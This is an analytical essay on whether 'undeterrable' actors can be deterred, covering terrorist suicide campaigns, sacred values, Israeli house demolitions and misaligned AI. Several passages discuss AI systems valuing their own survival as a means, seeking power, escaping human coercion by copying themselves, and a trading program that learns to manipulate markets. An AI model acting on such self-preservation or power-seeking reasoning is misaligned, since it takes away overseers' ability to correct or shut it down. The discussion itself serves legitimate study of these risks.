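# Can undeterrable actors be deterred? Terrorists, fanatics, rogue states and AI with unfamiliar values

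## What deterrence requires and why some actors are called undeterrable

Deterrence means getting an actor not to do something by making restraint look better to it than acting. Parents and tax offices do this every day, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and each needed to keep the other from attacking first. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars concluded that deterrence would not work against some actors. They reasoned that an attacker who intends to die has nothing to fear from a threat, and that some hostile governments seemed too reckless to heed one. An undeterrable actor, in this sense, is one that no threat anyone can make will dissuade.

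*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) disputed the claim that terrorists can't be deterred. It argued that states can probably deter many terrorist groups, if not from all violence then at least from cooperating with the most dangerous networks. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have since had the same dispute, because an AI system might one day have goals so strange that nobody knows what to threaten it with. Both disputes depend on what a deterrent threat needs in order to work.

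### Punishment, denial and their neighbours

Trager and Zagorcheva define a deterrence strategy as a threat or action that makes an adversary expect to lose more from some behaviour, combined with an offer, often unspoken, of a different outcome if the adversary refrains. The deterrer must impose at least some of those losses itself. A government that threatens to destroy a militant group's camps if the group bombs a bus is therefore using deterrence, while one that only warns the group that bombing buses will lose it friends is using persuasion.

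Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm something the actor values if it acts. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed or bring a benefit, for instance by fortifying the target. The strategist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction as early as 1959. Punishment works through fear and denial through hopelessness, according to a RAND study quoted by Wilner (2008) in *Global Counterterrorism*. Mazarr (2021), in *Understanding Deterrence*, reports that most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable. Troops standing in an invader's path are hard to misread, but an invader can always tell himself that the defender will lose its nerve before carrying out a threatened punishment.

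Prevention differs from deterrence because it makes an act impossible, whatever the actor wants or expects. A prison cell, for example, keeps a burglar out of other people's houses without changing his mind. Defence is different from both. Snyder used the word for measures that reduce the defender's own losses and risks if deterrence fails.

One measure often serves several of these purposes, and telling them apart requires knowing what the attacker was thinking. Wilner's example is airport security. After the September 2001 attacks, it became nearly impossible to carry a box cutter onto an aircraft. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to bring down an airliner with a bomb in his shoe, and in 2006 a group planned to use liquid explosives hidden in baby bottles. The checks seem to have affected the choice of method, but it is much less clear whether they deterred anyone from attacking aircraft,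 and Wilner leaves that question open.

### Seven conditions

Both forms of deterrence need an actor that grasps the threat and takes costs into account. Punishment needs a good deal more. Trager and Zagorcheva set out most of the requirements, which come to seven:

1. The actor understands the threat. Over Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990, Mazarr writes, the United States never made clear what it would do, and both attackers had room to convince themselves that they would get away with it.
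2. The actor weighs costs and benefits, at least enough for the weighing to change what it does.
3. It values something that the deterrer can reach. This need not be its life.
4. The deterrer can find the actor, or at least the thing the actor values.
5. The actor believes the threat. The deterrer must have the means to carry it out and a reason to: over the long run, punishing must not leave the deterrer worse off than letting the matter pass.
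6. The actor believes the assurance, which is the promise that the deterrer will spare it if it complies.
7. Some outcome exists that both sides prefer to all-out conflict, in which each does its worst to the other.

Denial can do without several of these. A good lock works on a burglar whom the police could never trace.

Most items on the list concern what the actor believes, which may have little to do with the deterrer's strength. Mazarr calls perceptions the dominant variable in whether deterrence succeeds, and notes that aggressors have repeatedly attacked clearly stronger opponents.

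Assurance is easy to overlook because a threat seems to consist only of punishment. Trager and Zagorcheva give a nuclear example of how analysts go wrong when they forget it. Having many more warheads can weaken deterrence, although it seems only to strengthen the threat, because the state also gains more from striking first. Its promise not to do so becomes harder to believe, and its opponent has a reason to strike before it does. Al-Qaeda poses the same problem more starkly. Wilner points out that the United States had vowed to crush the organisation, so its leaders could hardly expect the Americans to stop hunting them if they gave up terrorism.

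The last condition makes one kind of enemy impossible to deter. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that if each side wants exactly what the other dreads, neither has anything to offer, and the two will go on hurting each other. Trager and Zagorcheva accept this but think it seldom describes real conflicts, because two parties can hate each other and still both prefer some arrangements to mutual ruin.

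### A rule for the decision

One inequality holds most of this together. The actor refrains when

R > qG − pL

Here q is the chance that the act succeeds, G is the gain from success, p is the chance of punishment, and L is the loss that punishment would inflict, measured by the actor's own values. R is the value the actor expects if it refrains. The right-hand side is the net gain from acting, and every quantity in it is the actor's own estimate.

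If a group sees a 40 per cent chance of winning something worth 100 to it and a 50 per cent chance of a punishment worth −60 to it, acting is worth 40 − 30 = 10. If holding back is worth 15, the group holds back. The other rows show what happens when the punishment stops mattering to the group, and two ways to restore restraint without punishment.

| Case | q | G | p | L | Net gain from acting | R | Outcome |
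|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threat | 0.4 | 100 | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 15 | refrains |
| Punishment costs it nothing | 0.4 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 15 | acts |
| Same, with a better-protected target | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | refrains |
| Same, with a better alternative | 0.4 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 45 | refrains |

People usually picture an undeterrable actor as one for whom L is zero. In the rule, this removes punishment as an instrument. The other two still work, but they have to be stronger to make up for it. The alternative that was enough at 15 has to be worth 45 without the threat.

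A threat also fails without an assurance that the actor will be spared if it refrains. Suppose the group in the first row expects the same punishment whether or not it attacks. Refraining is now worth 15 − 30 = −15, while acting is still worth 10, so it attacks. A harsher punishment would not change the decision, because pL is subtracted from both values and cancels when they are compared.

R can also be very low for reasons unrelated to the deterrer's promises. According to Mazarr, Japan's leaders in 1941 believed their country faced ruin unless it went to war. An actor in that position may understand that fighting will be terrible and still prefer it.

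The rule is a simplification because it treats a 10 per cent chance of winning 100 as worth exactly 10, whereas some people like gambles and others fear them. Wilner cites a similar objection from the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who argue that of two equally rational actors, one may try to keep expected losses small while the other seeks the largest expected gain. The numbers are therefore useful for showing the direction of each term's effect, but not for predicting exactly when a real group will change its decision.

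### How the claim arose

President George W. Bush gave the official version of the claim in his *Graduation Speech at West Point* on 1 June 2002, within nine months of the September 2001 attacks. He granted that Cold War doctrines still applied in some cases. But deterrence, which he had just defined as the promise of massive retaliation against nations, "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with ...". By that definition the claim is nearly a truism, because such a network has no nation to retaliate against.

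That September the administration wrote the idea into the National Security Strategy, which sets out a US president's aims in foreign and defence policy. Scholars later quoted a sentence from its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*: "Traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". The stated reasons were that such an enemy's soldiers seek martyrdom and that statelessness protects it. The administration made a milder claim about rogue states, the official label for hostile governments thought to ignore ordinary restraints. It said that deterrence based only on retaliation was "less likely to work" against leaders who gambled with their people's lives.

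If threats could not deter an enemy, the United States would have to stop it before it acted, and the chapter goes on to defend pre-emptive attack. But the same chapter also relies on deterrence by denial, without using the term. It says that preparing to limit the damage from weapons of mass destruction would help deter their use by persuading enemies that they could not get what they wanted.

Bush returned to West Point on 27 May 2006 and said more flatly that terrorists, unlike the Soviet Union, "have no borders to protect, or capital to defend. They cannot be deterred" (The White House, *President Delivers Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy*, 2006). A few minutes later he repeated that any country harbouring terrorists was as guilty as the terrorists themselves, which is a deterrent threat aimed at the states on which terrorists depend. The administration's 2006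 National Security Strategy also reversed the 2002 position and treated deterrence as indispensable, according to RAND's *Deterrence -- From Cold War to Long War* (2008).

Commentators and scholars outside government took much the same view. The journalist Fareed Zakaria asked in 2003 how anyone could deter a person "willing, indeed eager, to die", and Wilner quotes several scholars who made similar remarks. The rise in suicide attacks gave them reason for this view. Trager and Zagorcheva, using data from the political scientist Robert Pape, counted 41 in the 1980s, 100 in the 1990s and 174 in the four years from 2000 to 2003.

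### Three reasons and the terms they attack

Trager and Zagorcheva sorted the case against deterring terrorists into three arguments: terrorists are irrational, they are too highly motivated, and they have no return address for retaliation. People tend to lump these together under the word "fanatic", but each would undermine deterrence in a different way.

The claim that an actor is irrational challenges the whole rule. If an actor does not respond to expected costs and benefits, no change in p, L, q or R will alter what it does. Deterrence by denial then fails along with deterrence by punishment, and only prevention and plain defence remain. Trager and Zagorcheva remark that this claim is more common in the popular press than among specialists.

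The rule still holds for extremely motivated actors, but its terms take extreme values. L shrinks, since a person who is willing to die does not count death as much of a loss. L may even turn negative. Wilner raises the possibility that al-Qaeda wanted more Western military intervention, hoping it would cause political and religious upheaval. If so, a threat to intervene would act as an inducement.

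Extreme motivation also raises G. If the group in the first row values success at 1,000 instead of 100, and the defender cuts its chance of success to 0.1, acting is still worth 100 − 30 = 70. That is far above 15, even though the group fears punishment as much as before. Making punishment certain lowers the value of acting only to 40. A large enough G therefore weakens both denial and punishment, so it is a more serious problem than willingness to die.

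R also falls if the group does not want any settlement. Hussein Mussawi, a founder of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, said that his side was fighting to wipe the enemy out, not to make it offer them something. If he meant this literally, the enemy had nothing to bargain with.

The "missing return address", a phrase Trager and Zagorcheva take from the political scientist Richard Betts, concerns p. A state cannot punish people it cannot find, and when p is zero the size of L makes no difference, so the threat of punishment does not deter even a fearful attacker. But hiding protects an attacker only from punishment. It does not get a bomb past a guard or make the alternative to fighting any worse.

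### The same question about AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. In the extreme case it has alien values, meaning final goals so unlike human ones that people cannot easily tell what it would hate to lose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example is a system that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a system might also place no intrinsic value on its own survival, in which case threatening to shut it down would seem as futile as threatening to kill a martyr. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent similar intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that even a chess program that aims only to win has a reason to avoid being switched off mid-game. In a passage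 quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), Bostrom expected that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that place no intrinsic value on survival would still value it to some degree as a means. So L need not be zero. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power serves most goals, but thinks it may predict little about an agent whose goals are unknown, unless that agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more critical and finds the informal arguments that AI would seek power unpersuasive.

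Even a strong form of the thesis gives an AI only some reason to want power, which is the term G. Whether it would try to seize power also depends on the other terms. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith lists these as the chance of success, how bad failure would be, how good the best peaceful option is, and how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that gives human welfare no weight and needs zinc for its paperclips. It does best by stealing the zinc if theft goes unpunished, but it buys the zinc if a credible sanction, such as a cap on its computing power, would leave it worse off than buying. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues instead that the threat of retaliation cannot coerce a powerful AI outside human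 control once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, doubted the peaceful option more than the threat, guessing that an AI with no values in common with people would see almost no worth in any peaceful alternative. Carlsmith concedes that deterrence would do little to restrain an AI that could take over the world easily and by many routes. For such a system q is close to 1 and p close to 0, and only an R about as large as G would hold it back.

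## Whether fanatics weigh costs

The claim that terrorists are irrational is the most damaging of the three arguments against deterring them, because it would rule out deterrence by denial as well as by punishment. But it conflates having strange or extreme goals with pursuing them without regard for what works. Only the second would defeat deterrence. A man who cares only about recapturing a shrine has an unusual goal, but he can still be deterred if he calls off a raid because the number of guards has doubled.

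### How little rationality deterrence needs

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in 1979 that "much less than full rationality" is enough for the main lines of deterrence theory to hold. Trager and Zagorcheva quote him in arguing that terrorists can be deterred even though their decisions, like other people's, mix rational and nonrational elements.

A deterrer can use the rule R > qG − pL even against an actor who does no sums, as long as the actor's behaviour shifts in the right direction when one of the terms changes. Take a group that values success at 100, expects to lose 30 on average from punishment and values holding back at 15. If it judges its chances correctly, it gives up once the chance of success falls below 45 per cent. If its leader always believes the chance is twice what it is, he gives up only when the true chance falls below 22.5 per cent. Deterring him then requires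 a better-guarded target, but is still possible.

Scholars had argued well before 2001 that terrorists do respond in this way. The political scientist Martha Crenshaw argued in 1981 that terrorism is best understood by what it is meant to achieve. Trager and Zagorcheva, who cite her later work, add that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose the methods that best advance them. They also point out that groups have often put interest ahead of doctrine, citing al-Qaeda's decision to cooperate with Iraqi Baathists against the United States before the 2003 war.

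### Pape's suicide campaigns

Suicide attacks are the hardest case for the strategic view. Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, tried to list every one of them in the world from 1980 to 2001. He searched an online database of world news and asked experts and officials about conflicts where the press might have missed some. He counted only attacks in which the attackers killed themselves, and he left out those that a state had ordered, such as Iran's human-wave assaults in its war with Iraq. The list came to 188 attacks, with 31 in the 1980s, 104 in the 1990s and 53 in 2000 and 2001 alone. (The somewhat different counts that Trager and Zagorcheva give come from his 2005 book.)

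Of the 188 attacks, 179 belonged to 16 campaigns, in which one group or a few allies struck repeatedly for a stated purpose. Pape took this as evidence against irrationality, reasoning that irrational violence would look random or at most follow provocations. Every campaign was over troops on land that the attackers regarded as their homeland, and every target state was a democracy. Kurdish militants used suicide attacks against Turkey but never against Iraq, although Iraq had treated its Kurds far more brutally. Pape argues that such groups target democracies because they expect elected governments to give in sooner and retaliate with more restraint.

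His best evidence is the timing of Hamas's attacks in 1995. That spring the Palestinian movement held back its bombers while other Palestinians negotiated an Israeli withdrawal from West Bank towns. In July its leaders concluded that Israel was stalling, and the bombings began. Israel then sped up the withdrawal, and Hamas stopped. Mahmud al-Zahar, one of its leaders, said that October: "We must calculate the benefit and cost of continued armed operations." The statement matches what Hamas had just done, though on its own it might have been a politician speaking for effect.

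Pape also argued that suicide terrorism spread because its organisers learned that it worked. He linked six of the 11 campaigns that had ended by 2001 to a significant change of policy by the target state. The clearest case is the American and French withdrawal from Lebanon after the bombings of 1983. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the United States could not stay and "run the risk of another suicide attack on the Marines".

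The other successes are less impressive. One of the six is Israel's 1997 release of Ahmed Yassin, the spiritual leader of Hamas. Israel freed him to get back agents whom Jordan had caught in a failed assassination, and Pape himself finds no sign that Hamas credited its bombers. Another is Israel's 1994 withdrawal from Gaza, which Israel had already promised in the Oslo Accords and then delayed. Hamas killed 15 civilians in two attacks that April, and within days the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw. It's hard to say how much the bombs contributed, although Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said at the time that the only response to them was to speed up the negotiations.

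Hamas had announced five attacks in revenge for an Israeli settler's massacre of 29 Palestinians in Hebron, but after the vote it dropped the remaining three. A group with a reputation for fanaticism gave up most of the revenge it had publicly promised when Israel moved faster than Hamas had expected.

However, such groups gain from looking undeterrable. By carrying out a suicide attack, a group signals to the target's public that retaliation will not frighten the next attacker, so more attacks are likely. Pape calls this "the rationality of irrationality", a phrase he borrows from Schelling. Speeches about loving death are therefore weak evidence that the speaker ignores costs. Wilner describes the Chechen squad that seized a Moscow theatre in 2002 and announced that its members wanted to die more than the hostages wanted to live. The statement echoed a message that an Arab commander sent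 to his Persian enemies in 634. The squad may have meant it, but saying so was also a good way to look undeterrable to a frightened audience.

### What a list of suicide attacks leaves out

Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, found a basic flaw in how Pape used his data. By their count, 178 of the 188 suicide attacks, or 94.7 per cent, aimed to end what the attackers saw as an occupation. Pape concluded that occupying more countries might well produce more terrorists. But that conclusion depends on how much more likely a suicide attack becomes when there is an occupation to resist, which the 94.7 per cent figure does not measure. Calculating this requires knowing the motives behind the 3,967 non-suicide terrorist attacks in the same period, and Pape did not collect that information.

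Ashworth and colleagues calculated what the attributable risk could be under the most extreme assumptions about the missing attacks. The attributable risk is the chance that an attack is a suicide attack if it aims to end an occupation, minus the same chance if it has some other aim.

| Share of the other 3,967 attacks that aimed to end an occupation | Chance of suicide tactics, occupation-related attacks | Chance of suicide tactics, all other attacks | Attributable risk |
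|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178/178 = 1.000 | 10/3,977 = 0.003 | +0.997 |
| 94.7 per cent | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| All | 178/4,145 = 0.043 | 10/10 = 1.000 | −0.957 |

Pape's data fit every row. Occupation might make suicide attacks much likelier, make no difference, or make them much rarer. (The article gives the upper limit as 0.944. Its own counts yield 0.997, so the published figure looks like a slip, and correcting it makes the range even wider.)

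The same gap weakens Pape's argument about religion. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, whose ideology was partly Marxist-Leninist, carried out 75 suicide attacks, more than any other group, and he took this as evidence against religious fanaticism as the explanation. Ashworth and colleagues imagine a world where religious extremists are rare but use only suicide attacks. A list of suicide attacks from that world could still include many secular attackers.

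This is a serious criticism of Pape's causal claim and of any advice about stationing troops that relies on it. It weakens the evidence on timing much less. A deterrer needs to know whether a given group starts and stops attacking as its prospects change, and the Hamas episodes compare one group with itself at different times. However, there are only a few of these episodes, and a historian who looks for a concession near the end of a campaign will often find one. Ashworth and colleagues themselves credit the data with undermining stereotypes about suicide terrorists.

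Pape's data also end just before suicide attacks became far more frequent. Crenshaw, in *Explaining Suicide Terrorism*, cites a count of 443 suicide attacks in Iraq between March 2003 and February 2006, more than twice Pape's worldwide total for 22 years. She writes that the attacks in Iraq challenge some of the general explanations.

### Who in the group does the weighing

Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, accepted that terrorists are rational but argued that they use terrorism chiefly to form close emotional ties with fellow terrorists, rather than to achieve political results. Part of his evidence is that many attacks are anonymous. Unknown perpetrators had carried out 64 per cent of terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968, and three in four attacks after September 2001 went unclaimed (figures reproduced in the 2009 blog post *All human beings should try to learn before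 they die*). This is odd for a group that wants a concession, since the victims can't give in to a demand if they don't know who is making it.

Those figures, however, cover all terrorism. Pape reports that the sponsoring organisations openly claimed most of the suicide attacks on his list, so suicide campaigns may fit the strategic view better than terrorism in general does.

Abrahms counted anonymity among seven habits of terrorist groups that he thought the strategic view could not explain. In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Staniland, Chenoweth and colleagues (2009) welcomed much of his critique but thought he had gone too far. They argued that a strategic account can explain these habits if it includes politics inside the group. For example, an attack that does nothing for the cause may still help one faction outdo another.

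Both sides in this exchange accept that terrorists can weigh losses, but they disagree about which losses matter to terrorists. If Abrahms is right, threatening the political cause or conceding some of its demands will achieve little. Threatening to break up the cell and scatter its members might work better.

They also differ on who acts rationally. Pape allows that many suicide attackers may be irrational or fanatical, and claims only that the leaders who recruit and direct them are not. Trager and Zagorcheva say the same of individual members. Abrahms sees nearly the reverse, with members getting what they joined for while the organisation may fail at its stated purpose for years.

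A deterrer therefore has to work out who makes the decisions. Threatening a suicide bomber with death is pointless, but someone else has usually chosen the target and the date. Wilner quotes the analyst Brad Roberts's remark that al-Qaeda's leaders are inspired by martyrdom, "but not their own". Deterring leaders achieves little if their followers ignore them, but Pape found that when groups announced a ceasefire in their suicide campaigns, it usually held for at least some months, which is fairly encouraging evidence that followers obey.

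Even suicide bombers may care what happens to their families after they die. The organisation and its supporters often give the families money or other rewards, and Israel tried to use the same concern to deter attacks by demolishing attackers' family homes.

### Values people refuse to trade

Some psychologists and anthropologists, including Ginges and Atran, argue that self-interest and cost-benefit calculation cannot adequately explain political violence and self-sacrifice. In Ginges and Atran's view, people with sacred values, which they refuse to trade for money or other material goods, act on "principles rather than prospects" when the two conflict. A common example of a sacred value is a people's claim to its ancestral land.

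In *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when someone tries to bargain over a sacred value. They presented Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students with compromises over issues that many of them considered sacred. Some of the deals included a material incentive, while in others the adversary made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

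In the experiments, the material incentive increased violent opposition to the compromise among people who held the issue sacred, while the symbolic concession reduced it. Ordinary bargaining theory predicts instead that a material incentive will make a deal easier to accept and that a concession with no material value will make no difference.

*Reframing Sacred Values* also draws on experiments with random samples of three populations involved in this conflict, and compares their answers with interviews of leaders. Much of the earlier research on sacred values relied on American college student volunteers, who could give their opinions on selling holy land but would not be asked to give any up themselves.

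An offer of money is supposed to raise R, the value of holding back, but here it seems to have lowered it. This may be because money turns a painful concession into a shameful sale. An adversary who gives up something sacred of its own is making a concession that the other side respects.

The experiments suggest that people like this do consider consequences, since the participants cared a good deal about what the other side did in return. Their refusal is better described as an order of priority. They compare two courses of action first by what each does for the sacred cause, and consider ordinary losses only if the two are equal on that measure. A man who would not sell his people's land at any price still prefers a plan that might recover it to one that certainly won't. If two plans are equally likely to recover it, he can choose the one that gets fewer of his friends killed.

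Denial can therefore work on a fanatic, because a hopeless attack does nothing for the land. A threat to the cause itself can work too. But he will not give up the cause to save his money or, in the extreme case, his life.

Al-Zahar's 1995 statement had this structure. He said Hamas would "never recognize Israel", but that a truce might last for days, months or years. Hamas would not bargain over recognition, but it openly calculated when to use violence.

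The experiments varied offers and not threats, so they don't show whether deterrence would work. A threat to someone's property might provoke the same anger as a bribe, or it might be ineffective. The researchers also measured opposition to a proposed deal rather than willingness to use violence. Ginges and Atran note that usually only a small segment of a population turns to violence, and that segment may differ from the public around it.

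### Raising the cost in the actor's own terms

If a group values its cause above everything material, a deterrer can try to convince it that a particular kind of attack violates that cause. Wilner calls this delegitimization, in which people whom the group or its followers respect condemn an act as forbidden or disgraceful until the group itself sees the act as harmful to its cause.

Even violent religious movements have rules that critics can appeal to. Wilner cites a Hamas leader, Abu Shannab, who told his followers that using poison was contrary to Islamic teachings. Osama bin Laden claimed religious authority for his war, so he could not interpret scripture however he liked without losing that authority. After September 2001, Islamist scholars complained that he had not given the Americans sufficient warning or a chance to convert, and that he lacked adequate religious authorisation for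 killing on such a scale. In 2007, two Saudi clerics known for rabble-rousing publicly opposed religious rulings that permit suicide attacks.

Criticism of this kind might change an attacker's conscience. It might also turn away the people who supply money and recruits, which hurts the campaign even if the attackers remain convinced. The best-known case seems to be mostly about this loss of support. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second in command, rebuked Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its branch in Iraq, for his savagery towards Iraqis. According to Wilner, Zawahiri complained that the killings alienated Muslims and damaged al-Qaeda's long-term goals.

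There is little evidence that any of this reduced violence. Wilner observed in 2008 that al-Qaeda in Iraq was far weaker than it had been two years before. But an American strike had killed Zarqawi in 2006, so the loss of legitimacy was not the group's only setback. The group later recovered and became the Islamic State.

A group's own standards can also hold it back from one attack but favour bigger ones. Wilner cites a report in the memoirs of George Tenet, the former CIA director, that Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003 because it would look feeble after September 11.

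Under Trager and Zagorcheva's definition, delegitimization is only persuasion unless the deterrer imposes some of the cost. States sometimes do, as in 1994, when Saudi Arabia revoked bin Laden's citizenship, froze his assets and induced his brother Bakr to denounce him on the family's behalf. Al-Qaeda still bombed two American embassies four years later.

### A machine that counts fines as costs

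People may not be rational enough for deterrence to work, but Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that some machines could be ideal subjects for it. They start from the economic theory of crime that Gary Becker developed in the late 1960s, in which an offender compares the expected gain from a crime with the expected sanction. Critics object that real offenders have poor information and do not weigh costs and benefits rationally, and that it is wrong to use people merely as a means of deterring crime. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to a machine that is built to maximise a number and, in their view, has no moral rights.

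Their running example is a trading program instructed to maximise profit. It discovers that it can mislead the market by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone fills them. This is called spoofing, and it is a crime when done with that intention. No human intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, and the program lacks the moral capacities that would make it blameworthy, so criminal law has nobody to punish. They argue that the law could still influence the program if the program treats a sanction as a cost against its profits.

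In their worked example, manipulation brings a gain of 10 and lawful trading brings 2. The chance of detection is 20 per cent, and detection costs 2 in lost reputation. The expected value of manipulation is then

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

and the program manipulates. If the law adds a sanction of 100, the expected value becomes

0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4

and the program trades lawfully. This is the rule from the previous section with certain success, and the program satisfies it exactly, with none of the boasting or wounded pride that makes human adversaries hard to read.

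Exactness has a drawback, though. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, any sanction above 38 would be enough. But if the program puts the chance at 5 per cent, manipulation is worth 0.05 × (−92) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.9, and even a sanction of 100 fails to deter it. With that sanction, the break-even chance of detection is just under 8 per cent. A human trader might be too nervous to manipulate at those odds, but a perfect maximiser would do it every time, so deterrence depends on the program's estimate of the chance of detection.

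An unlimited sanction would outweigh any benefit the program could gain from a crime, but Nerantzi and Sartor advise against one because courts make mistakes and some normally criminal acts are justified in an emergency. They would let a very large benefit outweigh the sanction, as a rough substitute for the moral judgement that the program lacks. However, a large enough benefit will then also outweigh the sanction for an unjustified crime, which is the problem that extreme motivation creates with terrorists.

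### Agents whose decisions no penalty enters

In Nerantzi and Sartor's scheme, people put the sanction into the program's calculation. The program's utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, reflects the interests of its user, who may end up paying the fine. Whoever deploys the program has a duty to maintain a mechanism that makes it comply. A project at the Max Planck Institute, with a book planned for 2027 or 2028, similarly proposes to build an "AI deterrence formula" into AI agents and to punish only the humans who fail to do so or who delegate carelessly.

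This may be a good way to regulate trading software, but in practice the law deters the firm, which then engineers the program. With a misaligned AI, that engineering has already gone wrong, so the scheme assumes that the hardest part of the problem has been solved.

Deterrence also requires people to know what the agent maximises. Nerantzi and Sartor mention that a system for recommending products might measure its success in clicks. Fining the owner would not reduce clicks, so a system that maximised only clicks would carry on as before. Someone who knew this could threaten to reduce its audience instead, but if the system's values were alien, nobody would know what to threaten.

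A more basic difficulty is that an AI system need not maximise anything in the relevant sense. Nerantzi and Sartor describe simple "reflex" programs that place an order whenever a price crosses a threshold. Such a program makes no predictions, so a heavier penalty changes nothing until somebody rewrites the rule. They also describe a *machina legalis*, which treats legal prohibitions as commands. It would refrain from spoofing because spoofing is forbidden, with or without a fine.

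They add that a designer could get the same obedience from a maximiser by giving compliance with the law infinite utility. This is close to a mathematical version of a sacred value, since no finite bribe or penalty can outweigh it. That is reassuring when the overriding commitment is to the law. If it were to finishing a task or following an operator's instructions, no finite fine would stop the machine from breaking the law to do so.

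Nerantzi and Sartor know that a machine could be built to treat every legal obligation as a command. They still want the law to set sanctions with the pure maximiser in mind, partly because a single mechanism could then handle both civil and criminal law. Civil law sometimes allows a party to break a contract and pay damages when that is better for everyone, and a machine that treats obligations as commands could not do this. They also compare the maximiser to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid the consequences of breaking it. They argue that the law should provide for such machines because it already has to provide for such people.

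The argument justifies having sanctions ready, but it doesn't show that a given AI system will respond to them. Developers train the language models behind many of today's AI agents to follow instructions and stay in the role of an assistant. Such a model might break a rule because its instructions or role seemed to call for it, without weighing the gain against the penalty. Researchers have seen simulated agents ignore sanctions. For such an agent, delegitimization may be a better human parallel than deterring Becker's calculating criminal, since convincing the agent that the act is not part of its role could work better than doubling the fine.

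Nerantzi and Sartor conceded in 2024 that true maximisers of the kind they describe were still rare and found mostly in laboratories and universities. They expected such systems to become mainstream as people entrust more important work to AI. Whether that happens depends on how developers choose to build and train AI, and a developer who wants obedience may prefer a system that follows instructions to a maximiser.

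## Threats of death against agents that do not value survival

A suicide attacker has already accepted death, which is the worst thing most deterrers can threaten. This makes the attacker the strongest example for the claim that some people can't be deterred. The leaders who send suicide attackers usually want to live, so ordinary threats can deter them.

A suicide attacker may value his life a good deal and still be unmoved by a threat to kill him, because he will die in the attack anyway. In the rule R > qG − pL, the threatened loss L is zero even if he would like to live. Suppose he values his life at 60, success at 100 and holding back at 15, and will die whether or not the attack succeeds. Attacking is then worth 100q − 60, so he attacks only if the chance of success is above 75 per cent. Someone who put no value on his life would attack at anything above 15 per cent. A threat of death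 deters neither man, but better guards would lower the chance of success and so deter the first man much sooner.

### What outlasts the attacker

The National Academies' *Discouraging Terrorism*, written by an expert panel after the September 2001 attacks, also takes the view that terrorists value their own lives until they decide, on their own terms, that salvation or the group's cause justifies suicide. They also value their families, comrades, organisations and way of life, and a future in which their side has won. Many care strongly about honour and shame. Most of these things outlast the attacker's death, so a deterrer can still threaten them.

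The panel was asked what terrorists value, but it refused to list those things and match each with a threat. Secretive groups have little reason to reveal what they would hate to lose, and their values shift with their opportunities and with the views of their leaders and supporters. The panel also warned that a group may take a threat as a provocation.

Who can threaten an attacker willing to die depends on what else he cares about. Respected clerics can deny him the status of a martyr, and a government can threaten his group or its political goals. It can also harm his family, as Israel has done for decades.

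### Demolishing the family home

Israel's power to demolish houses as a penalty comes from Regulation 119, which the British authorities in Palestine issued in 1945. The Israeli army demolished almost 1,400 houses in the late 1960s and almost 500 between 1988 and 1992, then stopped in 1998. It resumed in October 2001, a year into the Palestinian uprising known as the second intifada. The first house it demolished after resuming was the home of Sa'id al-Hutri, who had killed 21 Israelis in a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv.

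Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, tested whether these punitive demolitions reduced suicide attacks. They took the human rights organisation B'Tselem's records of the date and place of all 628 demolitions from September 2000 to December 2005, and matched them with Israeli security service data on where the 150 suicide attackers of that period had lived.

The army also knocked down houses because of where they stood, for example near an Israeli settlement or along Gaza's border with Egypt, where it wanted to stop smuggling through tunnels. It did not accuse the residents of anything. Benmelech and colleagues call these demolitions precautionary, and had records of 1,172 from 2004 and 2005.

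The study examined how many suicide attackers came from a district in the month after the army demolished houses there. It compared each of 16 districts with itself from month to month, allowing for changes in the general level of violence from year to year. A simple count would be misleading because violent districts produce many attackers and also lose many houses.

| | Punitive demolitions | Precautionary demolitions |
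|---|---|---|
| Change in attackers for each extra house | −5.9% | +5.1% |
| Standard deviation of monthly demolitions in a district | 2.04 | 7.99 |
| Change in attackers for an increase of one standard deviation | −11.7% | +48.7% |

Per house demolished, the harm from precautionary demolitions was nearly the same size as the benefit from punitive ones. The harm looks four times as large in the last row because the published headline figures give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in demolitions. A standard deviation measures how much a number usually varies, and it was about four times larger for precautionary demolitions.

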